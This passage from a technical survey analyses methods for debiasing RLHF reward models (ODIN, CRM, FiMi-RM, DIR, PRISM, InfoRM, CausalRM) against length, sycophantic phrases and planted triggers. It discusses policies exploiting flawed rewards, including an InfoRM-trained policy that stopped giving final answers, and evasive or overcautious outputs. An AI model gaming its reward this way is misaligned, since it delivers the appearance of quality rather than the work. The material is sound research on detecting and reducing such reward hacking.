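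Another term, $|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the weight vectors of the two heads to be perpendicular. Perpendicular weights don't guarantee uncorrelated scores, because the embedding's components may be correlated, but Chen and colleagues found that the term reduced the remaining correlation with length. They also normalise the weights, because a quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra losses. After training, they discard the length head and use only $r^Q$ for reinforcement learning.

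The quality head has no training target of its own, so it learns whatever helps predict the verdicts beyond what the length head captures. Chen and colleagues note that separating several rewards this way requires a training target for all but one of them, because earlier work had shown that unsupervised separation is impossible without assumptions about the model and the data.

In a test with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 22,065 preference pairs from the OpenAssistant dataset, ODIN reduced the correlation between the quality score and length to −0.03. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares orderings without assuming a linear relationship, fell from 0.422 for a standard reward model to 0.008. Accuracy on held-out pairs dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

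ODIN's quality head picked the longer answer more often than the annotators did, even though its score has almost no correlation with length. When the preferred answer was longer, the standard model was 86.8% accurate and ODIN 82.4%. When the rejected answer was longer, the standard model was 39.3% accurate and ODIN 45.4%, both below chance. The annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Given that share, the accuracies imply that ODIN picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard model.

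One possible explanation is that the correlation pools answers to many different prompts. If a prompt attracts long answers, a model can lower all its scores for that prompt by the same amount without affecting the Bradley-Terry loss, which only compares answers to the same prompt. This would reduce the overall correlation with length without changing any preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

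Chen and colleagues trained policies with two reinforcement-learning algorithms and many settings, then plotted GPT-4's judgments of the answers against average answer length. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies always beat the best policies trained on the standard reward model, even though the search for the standard model's policies included length penalties and used more computing power. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies when comparing policies with similar answer lengths. The students were told to consider brevity among other things, which may have favoured ODIN slightly.

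### CRM: matching scores across groups

A correlation needs a number such as length, and it detects only linear relations. The causal reward model (CRM) of Wang and colleagues works with categories and compares whole distributions. The developer sorts the training responses into $M$ bins according to the spurious feature. For length, Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins. The loss then adds a penalty for every pair of bins in which the scores are distributed differently:

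$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between two groups' averages across a family of smooth functions of the score. With a suitable family of functions, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Two bins with the same average score but different spreads would therefore still incur a penalty, whereas a correlation would miss the difference.

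The version in the formula, which Wang and colleagues call unconditional, enforces the marginal condition. Their conditional version first separates preferred from rejected responses, then compares bins within each group. Veitch and colleagues' reasoning implies that the choice between the two should depend on the causal structure of the data. Wang and colleagues derive only the marginal condition from their graph, and try the conditional version because developers mostly care about the answers a model should produce. They tested both versions on four kinds of bias, each time using Llama-3 8B as the base model and training a policy on the resulting scores.

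The sycophancy experiment used 1,727 examples in which a user suggests an answer but expresses doubt. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response with 80% probability and otherwise opened the rejected one. With a standard reward model, all 50 responses sampled for a prompt contained the phrase on 92.7% of test prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

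The advantage of the conditional version is consistent with the example of good and bad answers. The phrase correlates with correctness in these data by construction, so the unconditional penalty would apply to a score that measured only correctness, but the conditional penalty would not. Two features of the test limit what it shows about sycophancy. A policy that used the phrase in 49 of 50 responses would count as free of sycophancy on that prompt, and the user's suggested answer in the template is correct, so the phrase is not flattery.

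To test their method on length bias, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with various settings of it and 56 with a standard reward model plus a length penalty. The policies trained with their method won more comparisons at a given length. Reward models trained with larger values of $\lambda$ also ranked shorter answers higher. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in bias, but a penalty that biased the model against long answers would have the same effect.

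In the third test, on concepts, Wang and colleagues turned review datasets into preference pairs in which the preferred response names the correct sentiment. They then filtered the reviews so that positive sentiment always went with one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. The table shows their results averaged over the three concepts in each dataset. Bias here is how strongly the presence of the concept shifts predictions toward a positive or negative label, regardless of which. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept.

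| Dataset | Standard: accuracy / bias | Conditional CRM: accuracy / bias | Unconditional CRM: accuracy / bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (restaurants) | 70.1% / 13.9 | 98.6% / 0.6 | 97.7% / 3.8 |
| IMDB (films) | 73.9% / 18.2 | 57.6% / 6.2 | 88.0% / 11.7 |
| Amazon (shoes) | 67.0% / 9.9 | 82.4% / 1.8 | 65.3% / 2.3 |

The conditional penalty always reduces bias more than the unconditional one, but it lowers accuracy on the film reviews to 57.6%, not far above guessing. A model that has lost much of its ability to recognise sentiment will also show little bias. The unconditional penalty works well on the film reviews and slightly lowers accuracy on the shoe reviews. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work. A developer with a new dataset would not know from these results which version to use, and the causal graph that should decide this is uncertain.

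The last test was for discrimination. Wang and colleagues kept 35,567 examples from Anthropic's dialogues that contained words for age, gender or race, and sorted them into 60 demographic bins. They then asked the trained policies to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much each attribute changed the decision. When only a name suggested gender and race, the average effect was 0.224 with the standard reward model, 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the unconditional one. But some effects grew, such as that of gender in the same prompts, which rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty. The binning was crude, because the word lists include "white", "black" and "old", which often describe things other than people.

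### Catching non-linear dependence

FiMi-RM addresses a weakness of correlation penalties such as ODIN's, which can miss a nonlinear length bias. The linear correlation can be zero even when the score rises with length up to some point and then falls. Zhao and colleagues first train a standard reward model and let it become biased. They then train a small neural network, which can fit a curve of any shape, to predict the model's score from length alone. Finally, they train the reward model on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its score and the curve's prediction. They alternate between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve can follow whatever bias remains.

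The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases falling slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore overcorrect long answers. The next table compares the standard Qwen2.5-7B reward model, whose accuracies on the Anthropic dialogues appeared earlier, with three corrected ones. The last column was calculated for this reference from the accuracies. The corresponding share for the annotators is 58%.

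| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Share of pairs in which the model picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | about 64% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | about 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | about 57% |

FiMi-RM comes closest to the annotators' rate, and its overall accuracy of 69.8% is almost the same as the standard model's 70.1%. Matching the annotators is desirable only if they do not also favor length for its own sake. The method's penalty covers only the average score at each length, so scores could still vary more among long answers than among short ones.

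*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* goes further with a method called DIR, which aims to remove the information from the embedding before it reaches any head. Its penalty estimates the mutual information between the difference of the two responses' embeddings and a yes-or-no label for whether the preferred response is longer. Mutual information measures dependence and is zero only when two quantities are independent. A score computed from the embeddings can't contain more information about the label than the embeddings do, so removing that information from the embeddings is enough.

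The mutual information is too hard to compute exactly, so a small classifier learns to predict the label from the difference in embeddings. The reward model is then trained so that the classifier gives the true label no higher probability than labels taken from other pairs in the batch. This gives an upper bound on the mutual information only if the classifier is good. A weak classifier could miss information about length that a reward head can still use. The label also records only which response is longer, not by how many tokens.

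The results vary by feature. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. DIR may still have worked, because its penalty compares answers to the same prompt, while the correlation covers the whole benchmark. A model could be neutral to length within pairs and still show the correlation. The result was clearer for planted formatting, where DIR's model favoured bold text 51.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the standard model. DIR also did well with the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." In the harshest setting, the phrase appeared in 80% of training pairs and accompanied the preferred response in 70% of those. When the researchers added it to rejected responses at test time, the standard model's accuracy was 79.7% and DIR's was 86.2%.

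The same work criticises CRM for forcing the scores of preferred and rejected responses to have the same distribution, which would destroy the preference signal. But the penalty that Wang and colleagues describe compares score distributions across bins of the spurious feature, and their conditional version treats preferred and rejected responses separately. A fairer criticism is that requiring equal distributions across bins can be too strict when the bins differ in quality.

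### Features that nobody has listed

All these methods can penalise only the features that someone has thought of. Veitch and colleagues call it "a herculean task" to list every hidden property of a text that might matter. Their three-part division makes the full list unnecessary, but they still need to measure $Z$ or a proxy for it. Removing one spurious feature may also increase the weight on another. For example, length correlates with the number of list items and the amount of detail, and if these help to predict the verdict, a model that can no longer use length may rely on them more. Tien and colleagues saw their reward networks shift weight in this way when they hid relevant inputs.

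The list of features can be longer, but combining them in one set of bins quickly becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues treated their four biases in separate experiments. Three demographic attributes already required 60 bins, and ten features with two values each would need 1,024. A typical training batch has far fewer responses than that, so most bins would be empty at any step.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid this by giving each feature its own term. Their method, PRISM, measures length and variety of vocabulary by counting, and asks GPT-4o to rate properties such as sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair is

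$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\lambda_1 K\big)+\lambda_2 R$$

The kernel term $K$ is a weighted average of similarities between the two responses, one for each named feature. It is close to 1 when the responses match on all of them and close to 0 when they differ greatly. When the responses match, the named features can't explain which one was preferred, so the pair must reach a slightly larger difference in score. The extra margin is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For two responses with equal scores, it strengthens the training signal by about 5% at most. The other term, $R$, adds up the squared correlations between the score and each feature, much as ODIN does for length, and probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

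On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Its average accuracy of 71.0% was the highest in Ye and colleagues' comparison, and the next model reached 70.1%. But on the hardest of the benchmark's three levels, PRISM was 46.9% accurate, below chance, while another model reached 53.0%. As with ODIN, low correlations with the named features did not ensure correct rankings.

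Ratings by a language model extend the list to features that can't be counted, but they introduce the rater's own errors and make it easier to penalise the wrong thing. For PRISM, GPT-4o rates properties that include creativity and helpfulness, and Ye and colleagues describe computing a kernel for each feature, with no exception for these two. Helpfulness is normally part of what preference labels are meant to express. If the penalty applies to it as it does to length, training penalises a reward model for recognising helpful answers.

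One advantage of penalizing a named feature, such as length, is that other people can see and challenge the decision that it should not count. A method that works without a list of named features must still determine which features should not count, either from extra data or from an assumption about how spurious features differ from causal ones.

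## Splitting the embedding without naming the spurious features

Without a list of spurious features, a reward model needs another rule for deciding what its score should ignore. InfoRM and CausalRM both derive that rule from the preference pairs. InfoRM limits how much information the score can draw on, so that training keeps what best predicts the preference labels. CausalRM adds a second vector to hold what the score should ignore and trains it to be useless for predicting the labels. Both methods therefore treat information as relevant if it predicts the label. In much preference data, length also predicts the label, so it is doubtful that either rule can separate length from quality.

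### InfoRM: limiting the information behind the score

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied the information bottleneck to reward models. An information bottleneck is a training penalty that limits how much a representation keeps of its input while it still predicts the label. Let $T$ be the text that the model reads, $V$ the verdict, and $S$ the vector from which the model computes its score. With $I$ for mutual information, the objective is

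$$\max\; I(S;V)-\beta\, I(T;S\mid V)$$

The first term is the information $S$ carries about the verdict. The second is the information $S$ carries about the text beyond what the verdict provides, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Miao and colleagues treat the second term as a measure of information irrelevant to human preferences. But $S$ depends only on the text and random noise, so the second term equals $I(T;S)-I(S;V)$. The penalty therefore excludes information about length to the extent that it predicts the verdict. "Irrelevant" in this objective means unhelpful for predicting the verdict, and a spurious feature can predict it well.

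Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so Miao and colleagues train on a bound. The language model outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of $S$, the program draws $S$ from the corresponding normal distributions, and a small network $g$ turns the draw into a score. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(g(S_w)-g(S_l)\big)+\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(S_w)+\mathrm{KL}(S_l)\big]$$

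where $w$ marks the preferred response and $l$ the rejected one. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of $S$ for that response lies from a standard normal distribution. For a coordinate with mean $m$ and variance $v$ it equals $\tfrac12(m^2+v-1-\ln v)$. A coordinate that has mean 0 and variance 1 for every text costs nothing, and it also carries no information, because it is pure noise. To pass on information, the model must move the mean about or shrink the noise, and it pays for both. The bound charges the same price for all information, whether it concerns length, correctness or anything else.

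Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation where a fixed "gold" reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna, labelled pairs of responses in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models, of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on those labels, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. Late in training, the standard reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, whereas with InfoRM both kept rising. InfoRM's advantage was clearest when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. InfoRM also performed better when the policy trained on prompts from a different dataset. However, the gold score also comes from a reward model, so if that model favours longer responses, a learned model with the same bias will look accurate.

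In a second set of experiments, the reward models were trained on human preferences. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies' answers, with each pair shown in both orders. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 12.0%. Against a standard policy with a KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. The margin was narrowest against WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. On the AlpacaFarm prompts, which came from outside the training data, InfoRM won 30.3% of comparisons with WARM and lost 29.2%.

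The vector $S$ is also useful after the reward model has been trained. Miao and colleagues found that when a policy began to produce repetitive, evasive or overcautious answers, those answers lay far from the fine-tuned model's answers in the space of $S$. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, confirmed the pattern with four language models and 15 datasets and turned it into a statistical test. They measure each answer's Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the fine-tuned model's answers spread in each direction, and flag answers so distant that fewer than 1% of ordinary ones would lie further out. They use the share of flagged answers as a warning sign during policy training, and add a penalty on the distance to the policy's objective. The bottleneck has evidently not removed all information about what makes bad answers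 unusual, since they would not otherwise stand out in $S$, although this information may have little effect on the score.

### What compression does to a useful shortcut

The earlier worked example, in which length corrects errors in an imperfect measure of quality, shows how a bottleneck affects a spurious feature that helps prediction. (This calculation is also the reference's own.) In that example, length $\ell$ had a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, and the best weights for predicting true quality were 0.561 on measured quality $q$ and 0.263 on $\ell$.

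If the model passes on a single noisy number, $S=a\,q+b\,\ell+\varepsilon$, and the variables are normal, the amount of information $S$ carries about the inputs depends only on the ratio of the variance of $a\,q+b\,\ell$ to the variance of the noise $\varepsilon$. At any fixed ratio, $S$ predicts true quality best when $a\,q+b\,\ell$ has the highest possible correlation with it. Regression finds this combination, with $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 0.561 to 0.263. A tighter bottleneck lowers the permitted signal-to-noise ratio but does not change the best combination. Adding coordinates to $S$ would not change it either, since with normal variables and one target the optimal summary has only one informative direction.

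If the noise has the same variance as the signal, pairwise accuracy falls from 82.2% to 70.5%. But a reward model can drop the noise after training and score each answer by the mean. It then ranks answers exactly as the uncompressed model does and loses just as much accuracy when the correlation reverses, so compression alone does not reduce the model's relative reliance on a useful shortcut.

Real reward models differ from this example in ways that could help. A bottleneck discourages a model from fitting chance patterns or wrong labels in its training data, which may be why InfoRM did so well with 25% of labels flipped. The penalty also applies to each response separately, while the predicted preference depends on the difference between two responses. Length can vary far more across prompts than between two answers to the same prompt, since an essay needs more text than a sum. Putting weight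 on length then adds more to the penalty than its usefulness within pairs would justify, so training may reduce that weight. The same would happen to a causal feature that varies widely from prompt to prompt, because the effect depends on how a feature varies and not on whether it is spurious.

### CausalRM: a second vector and an adversary

Yang and colleagues built CausalRM as an extension of InfoRM. (An unrelated method of March 2026 has the same name.) They keep the noisy vector and the penalty on its information, and add a vector that the reward head never sees. The embedding $h$ comes from the last layer of the language model at the last token of the response. Four small linear components work on it:

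| Component | What it computes | Loss term | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Means and variances for a causal part $z^c$ of 128 numbers and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$ of 512 | $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}^{c}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}^{nc}$, the distance of each part from a standard normal distribution | 0.001 each |
| Reward head | The score, from $z^c$ alone | $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$, the Bradley-Terry loss | 1 |
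| Decoder | A reconstruction of $h$ from both parts | $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$, the squared error | 0.001 |
| Adversary | A rival score, from $z^{nc}$ alone | $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, the Bradley-Terry loss for the rival score | 0.05 |

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}-0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}+0.001\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}^{c}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}^{nc}\big)$$

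The language model, encoder, reward head and decoder are trained to minimize this total, while the adversary is trained to minimize its own loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, by predicting verdicts from $z^{nc}$. Because $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is subtracted in the total, the encoder and language model learn to remove from $z^{nc}$ any information the adversary could use. The reconstruction term is meant to prevent a trivial solution in which the two vectors keep almost nothing of $h$.

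In one training step, the language model processes both responses of each pair in the batch, and the encoder draws a $z^c$ and a $z^{nc}$ for each response. The reward head and the adversary score their respective vectors, the decoder reconstructs the embeddings, and a single update changes all the weights, including those of the language model. To train the adversary and its opponents in the same update, Yang and colleagues place a gradient reversal layer between $z^{nc}$ and the adversary. The layer leaves values unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. The published algorithm, taken literally, applies both this layer and a minus sign in the loss, though the written description makes the intended behaviour clear. An implementation needs only one of them. With both, the two sign changes cancel for the encoder, so it would learn to reduce the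 adversary's loss, while the adversary would learn to increase it.

After training, the model scores a response from the mean of $z^c$ rather than a random draw. That mean is a linear function of $h$, and the reward head is also linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant, just as with a standard reward head. For a given embedding, the split therefore doesn't rule out any score a standard model could give, including one that rewards length. Any difference between the two models must come from how the extra loss terms change the learned weights or the underlying language model.

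### Where the adversary pushes a spurious feature

Training pushes a spurious feature that predicts the label towards the causal part of the embedding. Length is an example when the intended split has quality in $z^c$ and length in $z^{nc}$. If length predicts verdicts, the adversary can use the length information in $z^{nc}$ to predict many of them correctly, which raises the total loss. The encoder can lower the loss by removing length from $z^{nc}$. But the reconstruction term is lower when length is kept in one of the two parts, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lower when length is in $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. Only the KL penalty on $z^c$ counters this, and it penalises information about quality and length equally.

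Without noise, the worked example allows two ways to divide measured quality $q$ and length $\ell$ between the two parts (this reference's calculation).

| | Intended split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Causal part | $q$ | $0.561\,q+0.263\,\ell$ |
| Non-causal part | $\ell$ | $\ell-0.6\,q$ |
| Accuracy of the reward head | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy of the adversary | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy of the reward head after the correlation reverses | 80.4% | 73.3% |

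In the alternative split, the causal part is the standard reward model's score. The non-causal part is the portion of length uncorrelated with true quality, so the adversary does no better than chance. Both splits allow perfect reconstruction, but the alternative does better on the Bradley-Terry loss and the adversarial term. It also leaves the weight on length unchanged.

It also satisfies Yang and colleagues' condition for causal invariance, that the score is independent of $z^{nc}$. The intended split violates that condition, because measured quality correlates with length. The condition applies to whatever $z^{nc}$ contains after training, and nothing in the loss makes $z^{nc}$ contain length. ODIN trains its second head to track length, while CausalRM penalises its second vector for predicting verdicts. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is recoverable when the data come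 from several environments in which only the spurious features shift, but their loss does not use environments.

The argument describes the minimum of the loss, but Yang and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, which may stop well short of that minimum. The argument also applies only to spurious features that improve the prediction of the label. A feature that doesn't improve it can go into $z^{nc}$ without penalty, but a standard model with enough data would give that feature no weight either.

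### Accuracy on preference pairs

CausalRM nevertheless did better than the other reward models in most of the published tests. Yang and colleagues trained it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, and with Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's dialogue preference data. They compared it with a standard reward model, with InfoRM, and with GoalRM, which adds a contrastive loss to separate the representations of preferred and rejected responses. The table gives pairwise accuracy, averaged over three runs.

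| Test set | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics, same source as training* | | | | |
| GSM8K | 75.5% | 80.3% | 74.1% | 81.7% |
| MATH | 60.2% | 56.2% | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| *Mathematics, other sources* | | | | |
| Algebra222 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 82.7% | 89.9% |
| GSM-Hard | 60.8% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| ASDiv | 90.5% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| MAWPS | 91.5% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 92.2% |
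| SVAMP | 88.6% | 86.4% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| *Dialogue, same source as training* | | | | |
| Helpful | 67.4% | 67.5% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| Harmless | 73.8% | 74.7% | 73.7% | 75.2% |
| *Dialogue, other sources* | | | | |
| MT-Bench | 68.2% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 57.8% | 59.3% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| SHP | 54.2% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 53.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 63.6% | 61.9% | 66.2% |

The standard model beats CausalRM on MATH, ASDiv and SHP. The SHP difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but the 1.8-point gap on MATH is not. CausalRM's largest gains over the standard model are 6 to 8 points, on TruthfulQA, Algebra222 and GSM8K. Its average score on the sets from other sources is higher than the next-best method's by 2.6 points in mathematics and 1.6 in dialogue.

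Yang and colleagues take CausalRM's larger lead on outside mathematics data as a sign that it relies less on spurious features. Measuring quality better would also raise its accuracy on new sources. The outside sets are not obviously harder, since the standard model averages 83.0% on them and 67.9% on pairs from its own source.

Accuracy also rises with the size of the language model in most tests. On MATH it goes from 51.8% with 1.5 billion parameters to 63.5% with 72 billion. These runs include no standard reward model of the same size for comparison, so they don't show how the benefit of splitting changes in larger models. The extra components add little training time. At 7 billion parameters, training took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for the standard model.

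### Length and the final answer

To measure sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues sorted the preferred solutions from the mathematics test pairs into bins by length and calculated the average normalised score in each bin. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.14 for InfoRM. It was also higher than CausalRM's for two methods that explicitly target length, at 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the kernel penalty of Wang and colleagues. The baseline models gave longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias in dialogue.

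All the solutions in this test are correct, so a model that scores only correctness should score every bin the same, and CausalRM nearly does. The slope in the other models' scores may not come from length itself, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and a model that gives correct solutions lower scores when the problem is hard would show the same slope. As with ODIN's correlations, the results also pool answers to different prompts, so they may not show how a model compares two answers to the same problem. A stricter test would lengthen a solution without changing its argument and score both versions.

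Yang and colleagues did intervene on a causal feature in this way. They replaced the final answer in a correct solution with a wrong one, or in an incorrect solution with the right one, and left the rest of the text unchanged.

| Reward model | Score falls after a right answer becomes wrong | Score rises after a wrong answer becomes right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% |
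| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

This is probably the best evidence in CausalRM's favour. Both edits can leave the final answer contradicting the reasoning above it, so a model that checked only whether the two agree would tend to lower its score for both. CausalRM's score usually follows correctness instead. This shows that the causal part holds some of the information it should, but it could also hold spurious information, because a score can respond to the final answer and to length at the same time.

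### The planted phrase

The test with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" comes closest to checking whether a label-predictive spurious feature stays out of the score. Yang and colleagues added the phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses. If they chose those responses independently, exactly one response had the phrase in 68% of pairs, and it was the preferred one in 94% of those. The feature is artificial, but it predicts labels well, so by the argument above it should end up in $z^c$.

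CausalRM averaged 70.6% accuracy on the altered test pairs from the same source, 1.7 points below the same design with clean data. The standard model lost 11.4 points, GoalRM 8.9 and InfoRM 4.0. ODIN and the kernel penalty, which this time both explicitly targeted the phrase, reached 66.7% and 67.1%. CausalRM also had the highest accuracy on pairs from other sources, at 61.2%, compared with 57.9% for the kernel penalty.

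Yang and colleagues added the phrase to preferred and rejected test responses "with p = 0.3", but they do not make clear whether they drew separately for each response or once per pair. How to interpret these figures depends on which they did. If they drew separately, exactly one response has the phrase in $2\times0.3\times0.7=42\%$ of pairs, and it is equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one. A model that always chose the response with the phrase would therefore be right in half of these pairs and would keep its normal accuracy in the other 58%. If they drew once per pair, both responses have the phrase or neither does, so a model that gave the phrase a fixed bonus, however large, would lose no accuracy.

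With separate draws, complete reliance would take the standard model from 70.6% to 61.9%, a drop of 8.7 points. The actual drop was 11.4 points, so a bonus for the phrase cannot explain all of it, and the model must also have become worse at judging content. Training on the altered data could have this effect. Once the model gives the phrase the bonus that best fits the labels (about 2.8 points of score), it assigns a 94% probability to the labeled preference in a typical pair where only the preferred response has the phrase. Such a pair then adjusts the weights about an eighth as strongly as it did at the start, which leaves less signal for learning about content. The starting model also differed, because Yang and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on answers that contained the phrase 80% of the time.

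If the phrase was drawn separately for each response, CausalRM would lose 9.4 points by relying on it completely. A loss of only 1.7 would then be good evidence that the phrase has little influence on its score, contrary to what the argument about the adversary predicts. If the phrase was always on both responses or neither, the test measures only how well each model learned about content from contaminated data. CausalRM would still do better, but the result would not show whether the phrase is in $z^c$. Adding the phrase to one response at a time and recording the change in score would answer that question.

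### Policies trained on the scores

Yang and colleagues also trained policies on each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For mathematics they counted correct final answers.

| Reward model used for training | MATH | Average, same source | Average, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.3% | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 50.1% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
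| GoalRM | 55.6% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 24.9% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 56.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM's policy scored highest on average, and GoalRM's policy trailed it by 1.5 and 1.1 points. GoalRM has no separate vector for spurious features, so a good result here does not require one. The standard reward model ranked MATH solutions better than CausalRM did, but its policy ended up worse at MATH than the starting model.

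InfoRM's collapse came from missing final answers. The prompt tells the policy to put its final answer in a box, where the grading program looks for it. Yang and colleagues found that the InfoRM policy increasingly wrote truncated or incomplete solutions with no boxed answer. In one example, it writes code to solve the problem but never gives the answer. The test with replaced answers suggests that the reward model allowed this because the final answer barely affected the reward. InfoRM's score moved in the right direction in fewer than 30% of cases. Leaving the answer out is a real failure to follow instructions, but the fall from 53.3% to 24.9% on MATH does not show an equally large loss of mathematical ability.

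In dialogue, the language model Qwen3-Max compared the policies. On prompts from the training source, CausalRM's policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 12.1%. Against GoalRM's policy, it won 42.3% and lost 16.1%. Its lead over GoalRM's policy was smaller on prompts from other sources, where it won 31.6%, lost 17.8% and tied half. Two other language-model judges also favoured CausalRM over every rival on average. The statistical analysis puts CausalRM's margin over the standard policy (wins minus losses) between 17.2 and 27.7 percentage points, but the margin on each of the six test sets in the main results is above 28 points, so the analysis needs correction. Both sets of figures favour CausalRM, so the direction of the result is not in doubt.

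### Where the gains could come from

Yang and colleagues removed the components one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table compares the results with those of the standard reward model, which has none of these components.

| Version | Mathematics, same source | Mathematics, other sources | Dialogue with planted phrase, same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% |
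| No reconstruction | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| No adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% |
| No KL penalty on $z^c$ | 67.3% | 81.1% | 70.1% |
| No KL penalty on $z^{nc}$ | 64.0% | 81.6% | 63.9% |
| Neither KL penalty | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% |
| One vector, no split | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Standard reward model | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% |

In mathematics, most of the reduced versions do worse than the standard reward model, including the one with two vectors but no adversary, so splitting the embedding does not by itself improve accuracy there. The adversary also appears to make scores depend less on length, because without it the spread of average scores across length bins rises from 0.03 to 0.13.

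The reward head never reads $z^{nc}$, yet removing the penalty on $z^{nc}$ lowers accuracy in mathematics by 6.1 points on pairs from the training source. The damage can only reach the score through the shared language model (or, indirectly, through the decoder). This probably happens because the adversary's loss has no upper limit. Without the penalty, the encoder can keep raising that loss by making $z^{nc}$ larger, and the resulting gradients disturb the language model. With neither KL penalty, accuracy in the phrase test is 46.0%. Unstable training is a better explanation for this than a shortcut, because even a model that relied completely on the phrase would score about 50% or above if it had learned anything about content.

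The comparison with a single-vector model probably doesn't isolate the value of splitting the embedding. The single-vector model's figures match InfoRM's in the main results on every test set, so Yang and colleagues seem to have reused InfoRM. They ran InfoRM with a KL weight of 0.1, following its published recommendation, and CausalRM with 0.001. The two models therefore differ by a factor of 100 in KL weight as well as in the number of vectors. The sensitivity analysis suggests that the weight matters, since CausalRM's accuracy was already falling when the weight on $z^c$ reached 0.01. InfoRM's higher weight may make its bottleneck too tight, which could explain its weak response to changed answers and part of its failure in policy training. A single-vector model with a weight of 0.001 would be a fairer comparison.

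Tuning may also have contributed to CausalRM's lead. Its default settings are near the peak of average accuracy on the same seven mathematics sets used in the main results, while the rival methods ran with their published settings. CausalRM's accuracy stays high over a fairly wide range of settings, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

In the phrase test, the version without an adversary still reaches 67.3%, compared with 59.2% for the standard model. Removing the KL penalty on $z^c$, the one term that could keep the phrase out of the causal part, lowers the result by only half a point. Much of the robustness therefore doesn't come from either mechanism that Yang and colleagues say filters the score. Random noise in the encoder and the extra demands on the language model may act as general regularisers that keep training from settling too quickly on one strong cue.

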